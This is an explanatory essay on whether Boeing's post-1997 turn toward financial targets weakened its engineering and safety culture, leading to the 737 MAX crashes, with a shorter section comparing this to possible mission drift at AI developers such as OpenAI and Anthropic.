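# Boeing's shift from engineering to financial management, and mission drift at AI developers

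## What is said to have gone wrong at Boeing, and why is it compared with AI developers?

Boeing is the largest American maker of airliners and a major defence contractor. In 1997 it bought a rival, McDonnell Douglas. Some twenty years later, two of its new 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. Many journalists, business scholars and former employees trace those deaths to the merger. They say it handed a company of engineers to people who practised financial management, running a firm mainly by targets for cost, margin, return on assets and share price. Some people now tell the same story as a warning about artificial intelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic are frontier AI developers, companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Both began with a declared concern for public safety and have since taken very large sums from investors.

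### Boeing and McDonnell Douglas

Before 1997, Boeing was known for engineering gambles that had succeeded. Larcker and Tayan's *Boeing 737 MAX*, a case study from Stanford's business school, lists several, including the pressurised 307 Stratoliner of the 1930s, the 707 jet of the 1950s and the 400-passenger 747 of 1970. The 737, from the 1960s, became the most widely used model in commercial aviation. In *Boeing VS. Boeing*, an article for Fortune, the journalist Jerry Useem (2000) called the company less a business than an "association of engineers" that had staked three-fifths of its assets on the 707. In 1997 Boeing made about 60% of all sales of large commercial aircraft, according to the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition authority.

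The old Boeing was not a well-run manufacturer, though its admirers tend to overlook this. Useem found that its factories still tracked parts with a manual numbering system from the Second World War, so changing one part on a 737's landing gear meant renumbering 464 pages of drawings. The company had 450 separate computer systems, few of which could exchange data, and it did not trust its line managers with cost figures.

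McDonnell Douglas was strong in military aircraft and weak in airliners. When it and Boeing announced their merger in December 1996, McDonnell Douglas's share of the jetliner market had fallen below 10%, the Los Angeles Times reported in *A Bleak Future Forced McDonnell Douglas to React*. The Federal Trade Commission's staff interviewed more than forty airlines, and almost all of them said the company no longer had any competitive influence. McDonnell Douglas had for decades invested less than its rivals in new models, factories and research, and most airlines would not consider buying its aircraft. For this reason, the commission allowed the merger.

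The merger took effect on 1 August 1997. McDonnell Douglas's shareholders received 1.3 Boeing shares for each of their own, so the deal's value moved with Boeing's share price. It was worth $13.3 billion at the announcement and $16.3 billion by the time Boeing (1997) reported its completion, and both figures are still cited correctly as the price.

Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas, which became a wholly owned subsidiary under the terms in the companies' *Proxy Statement* (1997), the document both sets of shareholders voted on. McDonnell Douglas' former owners ended up with about 28% of the combined company's shares. Its board chose a third of Boeing's directors from among its own members, subject to Boeing's approval. Phil Condit, a Boeing engineer who had led the development of the 777, stayed on as chairman and chief executive.

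Harry Stonecipher, the chief executive of McDonnell Douglas, became Boeing's president and chief operating officer, the second most senior post. He had spent 26 years in General Electric's aircraft-engine business before taking over McDonnell Douglas in 1994. In 2000 another McDonnell Douglas veteran, Mike Sears, became Boeing's chief financial officer despite having no direct experience in finance. Stonecipher retired in 2002, returned the next year as chief executive when Condit left, and resigned in 2005 over a breach of the company's ethics rules. His successor, Jim McNerney, led Boeing until 2015, through most of the 737 MAX's development. McNerney had come from General Electric and 3M and had never been a McDonnell Douglas executive.

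### The accidents

On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the bay twelve minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people aboard, as The Washington Post's *Book review* (2022) recounts. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 aboard. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading repeatedly triggered MCAS, flight-control software that pushed the aircraft's nose down, and the pilots could not recover. Regulators around the world grounded the model, and it stayed out of service for nearly two years.

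Then on 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Everyone aboard survived. *Boeing's long fall, and how it might recover* (Gates, 2024) describes the blowout as part of a decline in safety standards that had gone on for years. The earlier crashes involved a design fault, MCAS, whereas the plug came loose because of a manufacturing fault, so a single explanation for both would have to be found high up in the company or far back in its history.

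Under the American system of delegated certification, Boeing employees perform some safety approvals on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the aviation regulator. Larcker and Tayan report that critics of how this worked on the 737 MAX say the FAA deferred too much to Boeing's representatives, including on the safety documents for MCAS. Critics also say those representatives withheld important information that they had a duty to share with the FAA.

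### The "reverse takeover"

The popular account predates the crashes. In 2000, Useem reported that stock analysts spoke of a "reverse takeover" and that people in Seattle joked that McDonnell Douglas had bought Boeing with Boeing's money. He also reported that the engineers' union had struck for 40 days that year, and that the share of employees who rated Boeing favourably as a place to work had fallen from 61% to 39% in two years. James Collins, a business author who had held Boeing up as a model of lasting success, told him that the company would become mediocre if McDonnell Douglas's outlook spread through it.

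This testimony is valuable because hindsight about the 737 MAX cannot have coloured it. But the engineers Useem quoted were afraid of decline rather than danger. They complained that Boeing had no plans for an all-new aircraft and had lost its nerve, which does not by itself show that the company was becoming dangerous.

Useem took that step in The Atlantic in November 2019, after the crashes. Intelligent Aerospace's *The long-forgotten flight that sent Boeing off course* (2019) summarizes his thesis as finance coming to drive a company of engineers. The flight in the title took place in 2001, when Boeing's leaders boarded a 737 whose crew had prepared flight plans for Denver, Dallas and Chicago. Its destination, Chicago, revealed where the headquarters would move from Seattle. Readers have taken different starting dates from the article. Acquisition Talk's *Are Boeing's engineering woes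 due to financialization?* (2020) quotes a passage in which Useem says the shift began with the 1997 merger, while a Los Angeles Times columnist (2020) says he dates the cultural decline from May 2001. The difference matters because the merger brought in outsiders, whereas Condit, who came from within Boeing, made and defended the decision to move to Chicago.

The fullest account is *Flying Blind* (2021), a book by the Bloomberg reporter Peter Robison. He likens the McDonnell Douglas managers who arrived in Seattle to assassins and their Boeing hosts to Boy Scouts, a comparison that Negroni highlights in *New Book on 737 MAX Explores Boeing’s Phenomenal Descent*. According to Publishers Weekly's review, the book argues that Boeing's culture shifted in the 1990s and early 2000s, after which safety "took a back seat to profit". Robison looks beyond the merger, though, and puts much of the blame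 on a political climate that had turned against assertive federal regulation. A reviewer in The New Republic credited him with resisting pat explanations.

Dominic Gates, the aerospace reporter of The Seattle Times, mainly blames Boeing's focus on shareholder returns. In a 2024 article reprinted by The Spokesman-Review, he writes that since 2010 Boeing had paid shareholders $68 billion, through dividends and by buying back its own shares, when it could have invested in new aircraft. He also traces the management style to General Electric, where Stonecipher and McNerney learned it under Jack Welch. On that account, McDonnell Douglas was mostly how the style reached Boeing. Gates relies heavily on the analyst Richard Aboulafia, who describes Boeing's philosophy as "Share price. Share price. Share price." Aboulafia was more favourable in 2000, when he told Useem that Boeing was no longer the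 "sclerotic and paralyzed" company of two years earlier.

Scholars have largely accepted this history. Larcker and Tayan list the cultural change after the merger among six causes of the 737 MAX's failure, along with a compressed schedule and a lack of candour with the FAA. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Boeing’s Decline Traced to Decades of Catering to Shareholders Above All Others* (2024) endorses Gates's article but adds little evidence, and it wrongly puts the deaths in the two crashes above 500. The critics' best evidence is probably Stonecipher's own statement, quoted by Larcker and Tayan, that he had meant to change the culture so that Boeing would be "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". In the same statement, he insisted that it was still a great engineering firm.

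### From Boeing to AI developers

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory with the stated purpose of making sure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match or outdo people at most kinds of work, would benefit all of humanity. Gioino (2026) notes in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson* that Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela broke with OpenAI in 2021, in part over its approach to safety. They founded Anthropic with several colleagues. OpenAI now sells ChatGPT, and Anthropic sells a rival family of models called Claude.

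OpenAI and Anthropic both need enormous sums to train new models. In the autumn of 2024, *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, an article in the newsletter Interconnects, put the need at around $100 billion and reported that OpenAI was raising about $7 billion at a valuation of $150 billion. OpenAI's valuation has since risen far above that. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. OpenAI's business has the same legal form and is controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation.

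Two ideas connect these companies with Boeing, and writers often fail to distinguish them. Safety culture is an organisation's shared habits of noticing, reporting and acting on hazards, especially when doing so takes time or money. Mission drift is an organisation's gradual departure from its founding purpose. Boeing's critics mainly accuse it of losing its safety culture. Boeing had always been a business, although its engineers did not like to think of it as one. At OpenAI and Anthropic, however, protecting the public was part of the founding purpose, so a weaker safety culture there would also be mission drift.

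Although the Boeing story is famous, few named authors appear to have applied it to AI developers in any detail. The most direct comparison is an unsigned piece, *What Boeing's Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024), which the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published in the week that Boeing agreed to plead guilty to fraud over the 737 MAX. The Center grants that AI executives very likely mean what they say about risk. It argues that a looming launch date makes a shortcut tempting, that a shortcut meant for one occasion becomes a habit, and that habits change a company's culture. It adds that aviation at least has binding safety law, whereas the United States then left AI companies to regulate themselves.

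This argument depends only on schedule pressure, where the need to meet a release date makes people skip, shorten or overrule checks. It does not involve a takeover or a finance department, so it could hold even if the popular history of Boeing turned out to be wrong. The Center offers little evidence about AI companies, however. Its only evidence about their safety culture is a remark by a researcher who had resigned from OpenAI.

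Other writers raise the same worry in different ways. Interconnects argues, without mentioning Boeing, that AI companies grow more like ordinary technology firms because only a normal-looking company can raise the money for the next models. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, points to staffing and guesses that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Gioino compares Anthropic with airlines, focusing on advertising. Airlines learned to keep the word "safety" out of their marketing because it made passengers think of crashes, and she believes that Amodei's warnings have a similar effect on the public.

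### Four separate claims

The comparison, together with the usual reassurance against it, contains four claims:

1. Boeing's priorities changed, from engineering towards financial results.
2. The change made its aircraft less safe.
3. OpenAI and Anthropic show similar signs.
4. Their founders' concern about risk will protect the public.

One can accept any of these claims and reject the others. Stonecipher's own words are some evidence that priorities changed, or at least that he wanted them to, but they are not evidence about safety. A company can build good or bad aircraft whether it focuses on costs or on engineering. Fatal accidents are also very rare, occurring on fewer than one in 45 million flights in the United States, according to Larcker and Tayan. Two crashes with a common cause are strong evidence against a design, but much weaker evidence about the condition of a whole company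 over twenty years.

Only evidence about the AI developers' own conduct can show whether they have similar signs. The Boeing case is least informative about the role of founders. Boeing was founded in 1916, and professional managers had long been running it by 1997, while OpenAI and Anthropic are still led by founders who have publicly warned about the dangers of AI.

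## How did financial targets change engineering decisions at Boeing?

Harry Stonecipher said that he had meant to change Boeing's culture, and Larcker and Tayan quote his reason: "people invest in a company because they want to make money". Fortune (2024) repeats his remark without the reason. Stonecipher mentioned no aircraft, test or factory, and only particular decisions can show whether Boeing's engineers did anything differently. For each decision, it matters whether a document from the time gives cost or schedule as the reason, or whether later writers inferred it.

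### New targets and a new headquarters

In March 1999 Boeing's chief financial officer, Debby Hopkins, reorganised her department and said that finance "must assume a leadership role as a valued partner" to the business segments (Boeing, 1999). Warwick reported for FlightGlobal that she wanted shareholder returns in the top quarter of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. In July 1999 Boeing introduced a quarterly "Value Scorecard" for investors, which tracked inventory turnover, floor space, overhead and the number of suppliers (Boeing, 1999). The goal for floor space was 122 million square feet in 1999, 109 million in 2000 and, as a longer-term challenge, 95 million. None of the four measures covered safety or defects, though one would not expect to find them in a scorecard for investors.

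Phil Condit, an engineer who was still chief executive, supported all this. La Franchi and Jasper reported that he warned Boeing would shut down or sell "value-destroying" programmes it could not fix. He gave the 717, a 100-seat airliner that had begun as a McDonnell Douglas design, as an example of a programme in doubt.

The target that critics mention most is return on net assets, which is profit divided by the value of the assets used to earn it, such as factories, machine tools and inventory. In The Lean Thinker's *Boeing* (2024), one former employee recalls, 25 years later, a 1999 management training that made this ratio the measure to drive every decision. In public, Boeing preferred "economic profit", which is operating profit after tax minus a charge for the capital used. Boeing (2000) named it the company's yardstick for overall financial performance and offered most non-union employees,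 more than 80,000 people, a bonus of up to two weeks' pay for meeting economic-profit goals. Boeing did use return on net assets, but these documents don't support the common claim that it ruled the company.

When Stonecipher returned as chief executive in December 2003, he had a record of campaigning to cut operating costs and spending on new aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Some Hail, Some Fear Return of Boeing Ex-Exec*. Boeing had not introduced a new jetliner in years, and Airbus had recently overtaken it in commercial aviation. Barbara Beyer, an aviation consultant, told the newspaper she worried that he cared more about the immediate bottom line than about the company's long-term opportunities.

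Boeing justified its 2001 move to Chicago as a way to distance its head office from the airliner division, not as a saving. Condit, quoted by Larcker and Tayan, said that a head office close to a main business is "inevitably drawn into day-to-day business operations". One engineer later said that people could no longer talk comfortably with a fellow engineer about their reservations, and instead had to call a manager 1,500 miles away. Testimony like this makes it reasonable to infer that the move made hazards harder to report, but nobody has pointed to a specific warning that failed to reach Chicago because of the distance.

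### Why the ratio rewards outsourcing

A company can raise its return on net assets by earning more profit or by owning fewer assets. Outsourcing a part reduces the company's assets because the factory and tools used to build it appear in the supplier's accounts instead.

L. J. Hart-Smith, a senior Boeing engineer, asked in 2001 whether a 5% profit on a quarter of the work was not worth more than a 15% profit on 2% of it. To illustrate his percentages, suppose an aircraft is worth $100 million and Boeing needs a hypothetical 50 cents of net assets for every dollar of work it does itself.

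| | Boeing does 25% of the work | Boeing does 2% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Value of its own work | $25 million | $2 million |
| Profit margin | 5% | 15% |
| Profit | $1.25 million | $0.30 million |
| Net assets | $12.5 million | $1 million |
| Return on net assets | 10% | 30% |

Outsourcing triples the ratio but cuts profit by about three-quarters, so a manager would outsource to meet a target for the ratio but not one for profit.

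Economic profit is a fairer test because it accounts for what else Boeing could do with the money. In the example, outsourcing frees $11.5 million of assets and loses $0.95 million of profit. If capital costs 8% a year, economic profit falls slightly, from $0.25 million to $0.22 million. If capital costs 10%, it rises from zero to $0.20 million. Above the break-even point of about 8.3%, shareholders are better off if Boeing sells the factory, so a financial manager could have had a sound reason to favour outsourcing. But the calculation assumes that the margins are right and that the company loses nothing else with the factory, and Hart-Smith disputed both assumptions.

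A company can raise the ratio without outsourcing. The Lean Thinker points out that the obvious way is to run the factories better, and says Boeing had been doing that in the 1990s under the name "Working Together".

### Hart-Smith's warning

Hart-Smith (2001) presented *Out-Sourced Profits* at a symposium of Boeing's technical staff in St. Louis. The paper is one of the sharpest attacks on the habits that Boeing supposedly picked up from McDonnell Douglas, though Hart-Smith was himself an engineer from that company. He had joined Douglas, its airliner side, in 1968, and he said he wanted to save Boeing from Douglas's fate.

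Hart-Smith's main argument is that outsourcing has hidden costs. A company that outsources work has to write a fuller specification than its own factory would need, pay for transport, station quality inspectors and technical staff at the supplier, and repair parts that do not fit. Accountants book these costs as overhead instead of charging them to the outsourced part, and spread them over the work that remains in-house. That work then looks more expensive and becomes the next candidate for outsourcing. Hart-Smith takes this to its absurd conclusion, in which the sales department carries all the overhead and the company outsources sales as well.

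A second loss, which he thought much larger, comes from improvements that a company can no longer afford to make. In a cost-reduction study he took part in, about 90% of the suggestions could have saved money but for the one-off cost of making the change. He says few of those costs would have mattered if the work had still been in-house. The company also loses skills, because engineers learn from production how to design parts and write specifications. If it produces little, it will eventually have nobody who can do either.

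His evidence was the DC-10, a Douglas airliner that relied heavily on subcontractors. The suppliers made all the profits, he says, and Douglas absorbed the overruns. Later, when Douglas was planning a very large aircraft called the MD-12, almost all the potential suppliers preferred to be ordinary subcontractors rather than risk-sharing partners. He took this to mean that they knew subcontractors got the better deal.

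Hart-Smith accepted that Boeing had to buy engines and electronics, and he favoured outsourcing to shops whose machines could make more precise parts. He thought return on net assets might be a worthy goal for a whole production chain, including suppliers. The mistake, in his view, was to apply it to a single company, department or product line, which could then improve its own figure by pushing costs onto another. He recommended keeping enough production in-house to pay for new aircraft and train new engineers, and filling idle factories with other work before selling them.

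The paper contains no data on Boeing's costs and is hardly about safety. Hart-Smith feared that Boeing would lose the ability to launch new aircraft. Staff emailed the paper around the company and posted it on factory noticeboards in Everett, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing buzzes about 'source' of work* (2003). An analyst at Deutsche Bank called it "more of a rant than anything", while a professor of aviation business told the newspaper that the argument was basically sound.

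### The 787 and the Wichita plant

Boeing was then planning the aircraft that became the 787 Dreamliner. It already outsourced about 64% of the work, by value, on its existing models, and engines accounted for about half of that, The Seattle Times reported. Destefani's *A Look at Boeing's Outsourcing Strategy* later reported a similar range from a Boeing supplier manager, 65% to 70% of an aircraft's content. The 787 changed what Boeing asked of its suppliers, who would now design large sections, deliver them nearly complete and help fund development.

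Dan Becker, Boeing's vice president for manufacturing, said that the company wanted more partners on the 787 to share the risk and wanted to "dramatically reduce the cost of introducing an airplane". Another vice president expected to need half as many engineers as on the 777. Boeing also had a commercial reason to share the work, because 70 per cent of its products went overseas and some foreign customers asked for a share of the manufacturing as a condition of buying. Neither vice president mentioned return on net assets. Hart-Smith's admirers infer that it influenced the 787 because the plan was the kind that would raise this ratio.

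Boeing had expected the aircraft to enter service by 2008, but it did not do so until 2011. *An Integrated Outsourcing Framework*, a peer-reviewed analysis, calls it the longest-delayed programme in the company's history. Press estimates put the extra cost at between $12 billion and $18 billion. Michael Hiltzik found, in a Los Angeles Times column cited by the Columbia Journalism Review, that some suppliers' pieces did not fit together, the same failure Hart-Smith had described. Jim Albaugh, who by then ran Boeing's airliner business, conceded in an interview quoted by a Daily Kos blogger, "We went too much with outsourcing."

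The 787's delays strongly support Hart-Smith's argument, but outsourcing was not the only likely cause. Boeing was also building the aircraft largely out of composite materials, using new production methods, and would probably have had some delay even if it had done all the work in Seattle. The damage was mainly financial. Regulators grounded the 787 in 2013 because of battery problems, but the delays themselves do not show that the aircraft was unsafe.

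Boeing's plant in Wichita, Kansas, is a less certain case, though Hart-Smith had used it as a good example. On older 737s, Wichita made the fuselage in three barrel-shaped sections that never quite lined up when workers joined them in Seattle. For the next generation of the aircraft, Boeing moved the joining from its Seattle factory to its Wichita factory and redesigned the joints to suit. In 2005 Boeing sold the Wichita plant, which became an independent company, Spirit AeroSystems, and continued to supply 737 fuselages.

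The sale is almost a textbook use of the ratio, since it took the factory off Boeing's accounts while Boeing kept receiving the fuselages. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights says that Boeing sold to cut costs and please investors, and that the sale weakened quality control, but it cites no internal document for either claim. Twin Cities Business' *Boeing Debacle Unmasks Tension Between Safety and Profits* quotes a note in which Ronald Epstein, an analyst at Bank of America, blamed both companies for an "obsession with financial metrics." The sale is not solely to blame for the 2024 door-plug blowout, because the plug came from Spirit but was opened or removed at Boeing's own factory in Renton, near Seattle.

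### The decision to re-engine the 737

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that improved fuel efficiency by 15%. Fuel makes up 15% to 20% of an airline's spending, and American Airlines, a long-standing Boeing customer, told Boeing it would order hundreds of the new Airbus unless Boeing could offer something comparable. According to Larcker and Tayan, an all-new aircraft would have taken Boeing five to nine years, and a modified 737 three to five. In August 2011 Boeing announced the modified version, the 737 MAX.

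Larcker and Tayan attribute Boeing's choice to put new engines on an old design to the threat from Airbus. The timing makes that convincing, but we can only infer how Boeing's leaders weighed speed against cost. Critics also see the influence of a financial culture, and the words of Jim McNerney, the chief executive who approved the MAX, give them some support. Fortune quotes him speaking of "a big moonshot" every 25 years, with the 707 and the 787 as examples, and offers this as proof that he went even further than Stonecipher. But Airbus had just made the same kind of choice, so the choice alone does not show that financial managers had taken control.

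The 737 was less suited to larger engines than the A320. It sat lower, so the engines would not fit in the old position under the wing. Longer landing gear would have required pilot training and an expensive redesign of the wings and fuselage. Boeing instead mounted the engines further forward. This tended to pitch the aircraft's nose up under power, which Boeing addressed with software called MCAS.

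### Avoiding simulator training

Most of the internal documents on what followed come from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation, drawing on an estimated 600,000 pages of records. Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. That is a reason to treat the report's wording with caution, but less of a reason to doubt the emails, minutes and slides it cites, which are Boeing's own.

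When a manufacturer modifies an aircraft, the FAA decides how much new training its pilots need, on a scale from Level A to Level E. Levels A and B require only a notice, a class or a computer course. From Level C upwards, pilots must train in a simulator or in the air, which is expensive for airlines. Larcker and Tayan report that Southwest Airlines, the first customer for the MAX, had a contract that obliged Boeing to cut the price of each aircraft by $1 million if the FAA required simulator training. Boeing made avoiding simulator training a directive for the whole programme.

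Two decisions about the 737 MAX provide direct evidence that cost influenced engineering. In 2013 an engineer proposed giving the plane synthetic airspeed, a computed estimate that can be checked against the measured speed. The 787 already had it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that managers rejected the proposal because of its cost and because it might have made simulator training necessary. The same year, Boeing asked the FAA to exempt the MAX from the requirement for a modern crew-alerting system, which ranks warnings for pilots when several go off at once. Boeing argued that installing one would be impractical and too expensive, and the FAA agreed. The committee's staff said only that such a system may have reduced confusion in the cockpit in both accidents.

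Boeing documents show that cost and training concerns shaped what the company told the FAA about MCAS, the software that later figured in both crashes. In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to the speed trim system, an existing feature of the 737. They did so because, according to the minutes of their meeting, "there may be a greater certification and training impact" if Boeing emphasised that MCAS was a new function. A separate Boeing record of the issue mentions cost. One of the employees who acted for the FAA under delegated certification agreed with the plan, and the committee found no evidence that this person told the FAA.

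### One sensor

The 737 MAX had two sensors to measure its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. MCAS used only one of them at a time, so a single bad reading could trigger it. Larcker and Tayan say this broke with the long-standing practice of requiring a backup for any critical system, and that these sensors were known to be unreliable. In 2015 one of Boeing's delegated staff asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, but Boeing delivered the aircraft with that vulnerability.

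The evidence that cost-cutting led Boeing to make MCAS rely on a single sensor is weaker than the evidence for the decisions on training, though people often cite it as the plainest case. The aircraft already had a second sensor, so Boeing did not save money by leaving one out. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure attributes the design to faulty assumptions, above all that pilots would quickly recognise and correct a malfunction. If that had been true, a single sensor might have been tolerable. Boeing also failed to classify MCAS as a safety-critical system, a classification that would have brought closer scrutiny from the FAA. The minutes of 2013 make it plausible that Boeing wanted to avoid that scrutiny, but this is still an inference. Ordinary engineering error explains much of the design.

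Boeing had evidence that pilots could take longer to respond to MCAS than the four seconds federal guidelines assume. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and he judged the result "catastrophic", which in aviation means likely to kill people. Four of Boeing's delegated staff knew of the test, and the committee found no sign that any of them told the FAA. Boeing was not legally required to report it.

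### What the FAA and the pilots did not know

In March 2016, late in the MAX programme, its two senior managers, Keith Leverkuhn and Michael Teal, approved a redesign of MCAS that let it move the tail's stabiliser further at low speed. They had an engineering reason, which was to meet an FAA requirement on how the aircraft behaves near a stall. Within hours of the approval, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove all references to MCAS from the pilots' operating manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash.

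The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps. The motive for the second step is clearer than the timing. Larcker and Tayan write that Boeing employees who dealt with the FAA had to lobby to keep technical changes out of training manuals, for fear that the extra text would lead to more training. Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 was later charged with giving the FAA false and incomplete information, and a jury acquitted him. The verdict concerns only his guilt and does not change what the FAA knew, but it is a reason not to treat the episode as a proven conspiracy.

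Boeing also withheld information about two other problems. In 2016, one of its delegated staff raised concerns inside the company about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor data, the combination that led to both crashes. The employee did not report these concerns to the FAA. Boeing also knew that an alert meant to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft, but it kept delivering them. The committee accepts that some of the failures to inform the FAA broke no rule.

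### Pressure on the people doing the checks

Cost and schedule also affected testing. In July 2012, Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the retesting of the aircraft's electronics to lower the programme's costs. It also considered cutting 3,000 hours from support for flight tests and 8,000 from the engineering simulator. An internal presentation records all of this, including the motive. No one has shown that the lost hours of testing would have exposed the flaw in MCAS.

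The managers of the MAX kept a countdown clock in their conference room, set first to the day the aircraft would be powered up and then to its first flight. Leverkuhn described it to the committee's staff as an "excitement generator" and admitted that it also reminded people of the schedule. After the first flight in 2016, Boeing gave Teal, the chief project engineer, restricted stock options to thank him for keeping to that schedule. Larcker and Tayan write that engineers told investigators and reporters they had produced drawings at roughly twice the normal pace.

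Boeing's reporting lines probably made this worse. The engineers who designed the MAX answered to the heads of their business units, not to Teal, who had to approve the key decisions. He testified that he had not known that MCAS relied on one sensor or could activate repeatedly. Boeing's board had no safety committee, and one director said that safety "was just a given". Larcker and Tayan connect all this with the financial culture at the top. By their account, Dennis Muilenburg was the only engineer among the most senior executives during the MAX's development. But having an engineer in charge was evidently no safeguard, since Muilenburg was chief executive when both aircraft crashed and for some time insisted that nothing was wrong with the design.

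In November 2016, Boeing surveyed the staff who performed delegated certification. Of those who replied, 39% said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the results to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The figures are alarming because these employees were supposed to represent the regulator inside the company. Although the survey recorded perceptions, it is good evidence that Boeing's safety culture was weak in 2016. It does not show when the culture became weak, because there is no matching survey from before 1997.

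Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the Renton factory and a retired naval officer, gave the most explicit warning. In June 2018, four months before the Lion Air crash, he emailed Scott Campbell, general manager of the 737 programme, about schedule pressure and falling quality on the production line. He wrote that for the first time in his life he was "hesitant about putting my family on a Boeing airplane". When they met five weeks later, Pierson told Campbell that the military would stop production in such circumstances. By Pierson's account, Campbell answered that "the military is not a profit-making organization". Boeing raised the production rate and brought back retired employees to keep the line moving.

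Pierson's testimony is the only source for Campbell's reply, but the email exists and production did increase. The sensor that failed on the Lion Air plane was a refurbished part that an airline mechanic had installed the day before the crash, and the flaw in MCAS came from the design office, so it would be wrong to conclude that Boeing could have prevented the crash by listening to Pierson. He had warned about defects in assembly, which seems to fit the later door-plug blowout better than the crashes.

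### Where the cash went

The last part of the case is Boeing's payments to shareholders, which Dominic Gates puts at $68 billion, a figure the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights repeats. The total comes from analysts at Melius Research. It combines buybacks and dividends, is not compared with research spending, and covers a longer period than the development of the MAX.

Investors approved of Boeing's focus on financial targets for a long time. Its share price reached a record $440.62 on 1 March 2019, four months after the first crash and nine days before the second (Azinheira, 2025, *A Journey into Boeing's Turbulent Route*). A company that judged its performance by share price would have seen no sign of a safety problem that week.

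The payouts weaken the excuse that Boeing lacked the money for more testing or for a new aircraft later in the decade. They are poor evidence about its 2011 decision to re-engine the 737, because almost all of the period Melius counted came later. No document cited by the House committee shows anyone refusing a safety feature on the MAX to pay for a buyback. The refusals on record were about the programme's cost, its schedule and pilot training.

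## Did the merger cause Boeing's decline?

Cost and schedule shaped decisions on the 737 MAX between 2011 and 2018, but the merger took place in 1997. To blame the merger for the crashes, one has to show that Boeing was safer before it and would not have changed in much the same way without it. Many Boeing employees were confident of both. The accident record is far less clear, and Boeing faced several other pressures in the same years.

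### The employee survey

The best evidence that the merger changed Boeing comes from *Turbulence* (2010), a book by Edward Greenberg, Leon Grunberg, Sarah Moore and Patricia Sikora, who followed workers in Boeing's airliner division, around Seattle, from 1996 to 2006. Hurt (2010), who reviewed the book for the New York Times, dates their four surveys to 1997, 2000, 2003 and 2006. The researchers tracked 525 workers and managers who stayed at Boeing throughout, and scores of people who left. They also held about 60 interviews and 20 focus groups, according to *Why workers fell out of love with Boeing* (2011), an interview with two of them in the union newspaper NW Labor Press.

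Attitudes towards the company generally worsened from the first survey to the third and then improved somewhat. In *Rough Landings*, a magazine article adapted from the book, Greenberg, Grunberg and colleagues (2010) attribute the fall in satisfaction and commitment to the merger, repeated layoffs, cultural changes and a focus on short-term profits. Employees especially resented a 1998 speech in which Harry Stonecipher told them to stop behaving like a family and become more like a team. Some still blamed him by name years later. By the end of the study, managers were as likely as other staff to say they intended to quit.

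Greenberg and colleagues' most important finding for safety is that a "culture of fear, distrust and silence", which they date to about the time of the merger, kept vital information from managers. This comes close to defining a poor safety culture, but their main example is a business decision. Employees had warned, to no effect, that Boeing was giving away too much of the 787. The published survey results cover attitudes, health and family life, but not how often people reported hazards or what happened when they did.

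The sample has weaknesses too. *Surviving repeated waves of organizational downsizing* (2006), a journal article that appears to describe the same group of workers, reports that researchers targeted 3,700 employees and that 776 answered all of the first three surveys. Hourly workers made up half of those targeted but less than a third of the 776. On these figures, the 525 who remained at the end were about one in seven of the original group. It is hard to say which way this biases the results, because unhappy people may have been keener to answer, but many of the unhappiest had presumably left.

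The timing of the surveys is a bigger problem than the sample. The first survey took place in 1996 or 1997, depending on the account, so the researchers have at most one measurement from before the merger and cannot show whether morale was already falling. They also had no comparison company. Morale was lowest in 2003. After the attacks of September 2001, airlines had put off buying aircraft and Boeing had cut about 30,000 jobs. Grunberg told NW Labor Press that a "careless, cavalier attitude to layoffs" had hurt morale more than new production methods had. He thought layoffs had once followed the business cycle but had become part of the strategy. But the slump after 2001 would have forced any management to lay off thousands.

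Morale also recovered. *The Changing Workplace and Its Effects* (Grunberg, Moore and colleagues, 2008) does not name the company, but it reports on the same number of workers over the same length of time. Most of the workers' attitudes had returned to their original levels by the fourth survey, shortly after the company's finances improved. By then Boeing had launched the 787 and was receiving many orders. Morale seems to have followed orders at least as closely as it followed the merger. If the silence persisted while morale recovered, as the researchers believe, then morale is a poor guide to safety culture.

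### The strike and the ethics review

On 9 February 2000 more than 17,000 Boeing engineers and technicians began the 40-day strike that Useem had counted among the symptoms of the merger. Their union's executive director, Charles Bofferding, complained in *Prideless In Seattle* (Braham, 2000) of "an obsession with short-term costs" since 1997. Jim Dagnon, the executive in charge of personnel, had made matters worse by saying that Boeing was changing from a company where engineers were "the center of the universe" into one where costs and efficiency mattered as much as good design. Boeing denied that its commitment to engineering had weakened, and said its research budget had fallen because it had no large new aircraft under development.

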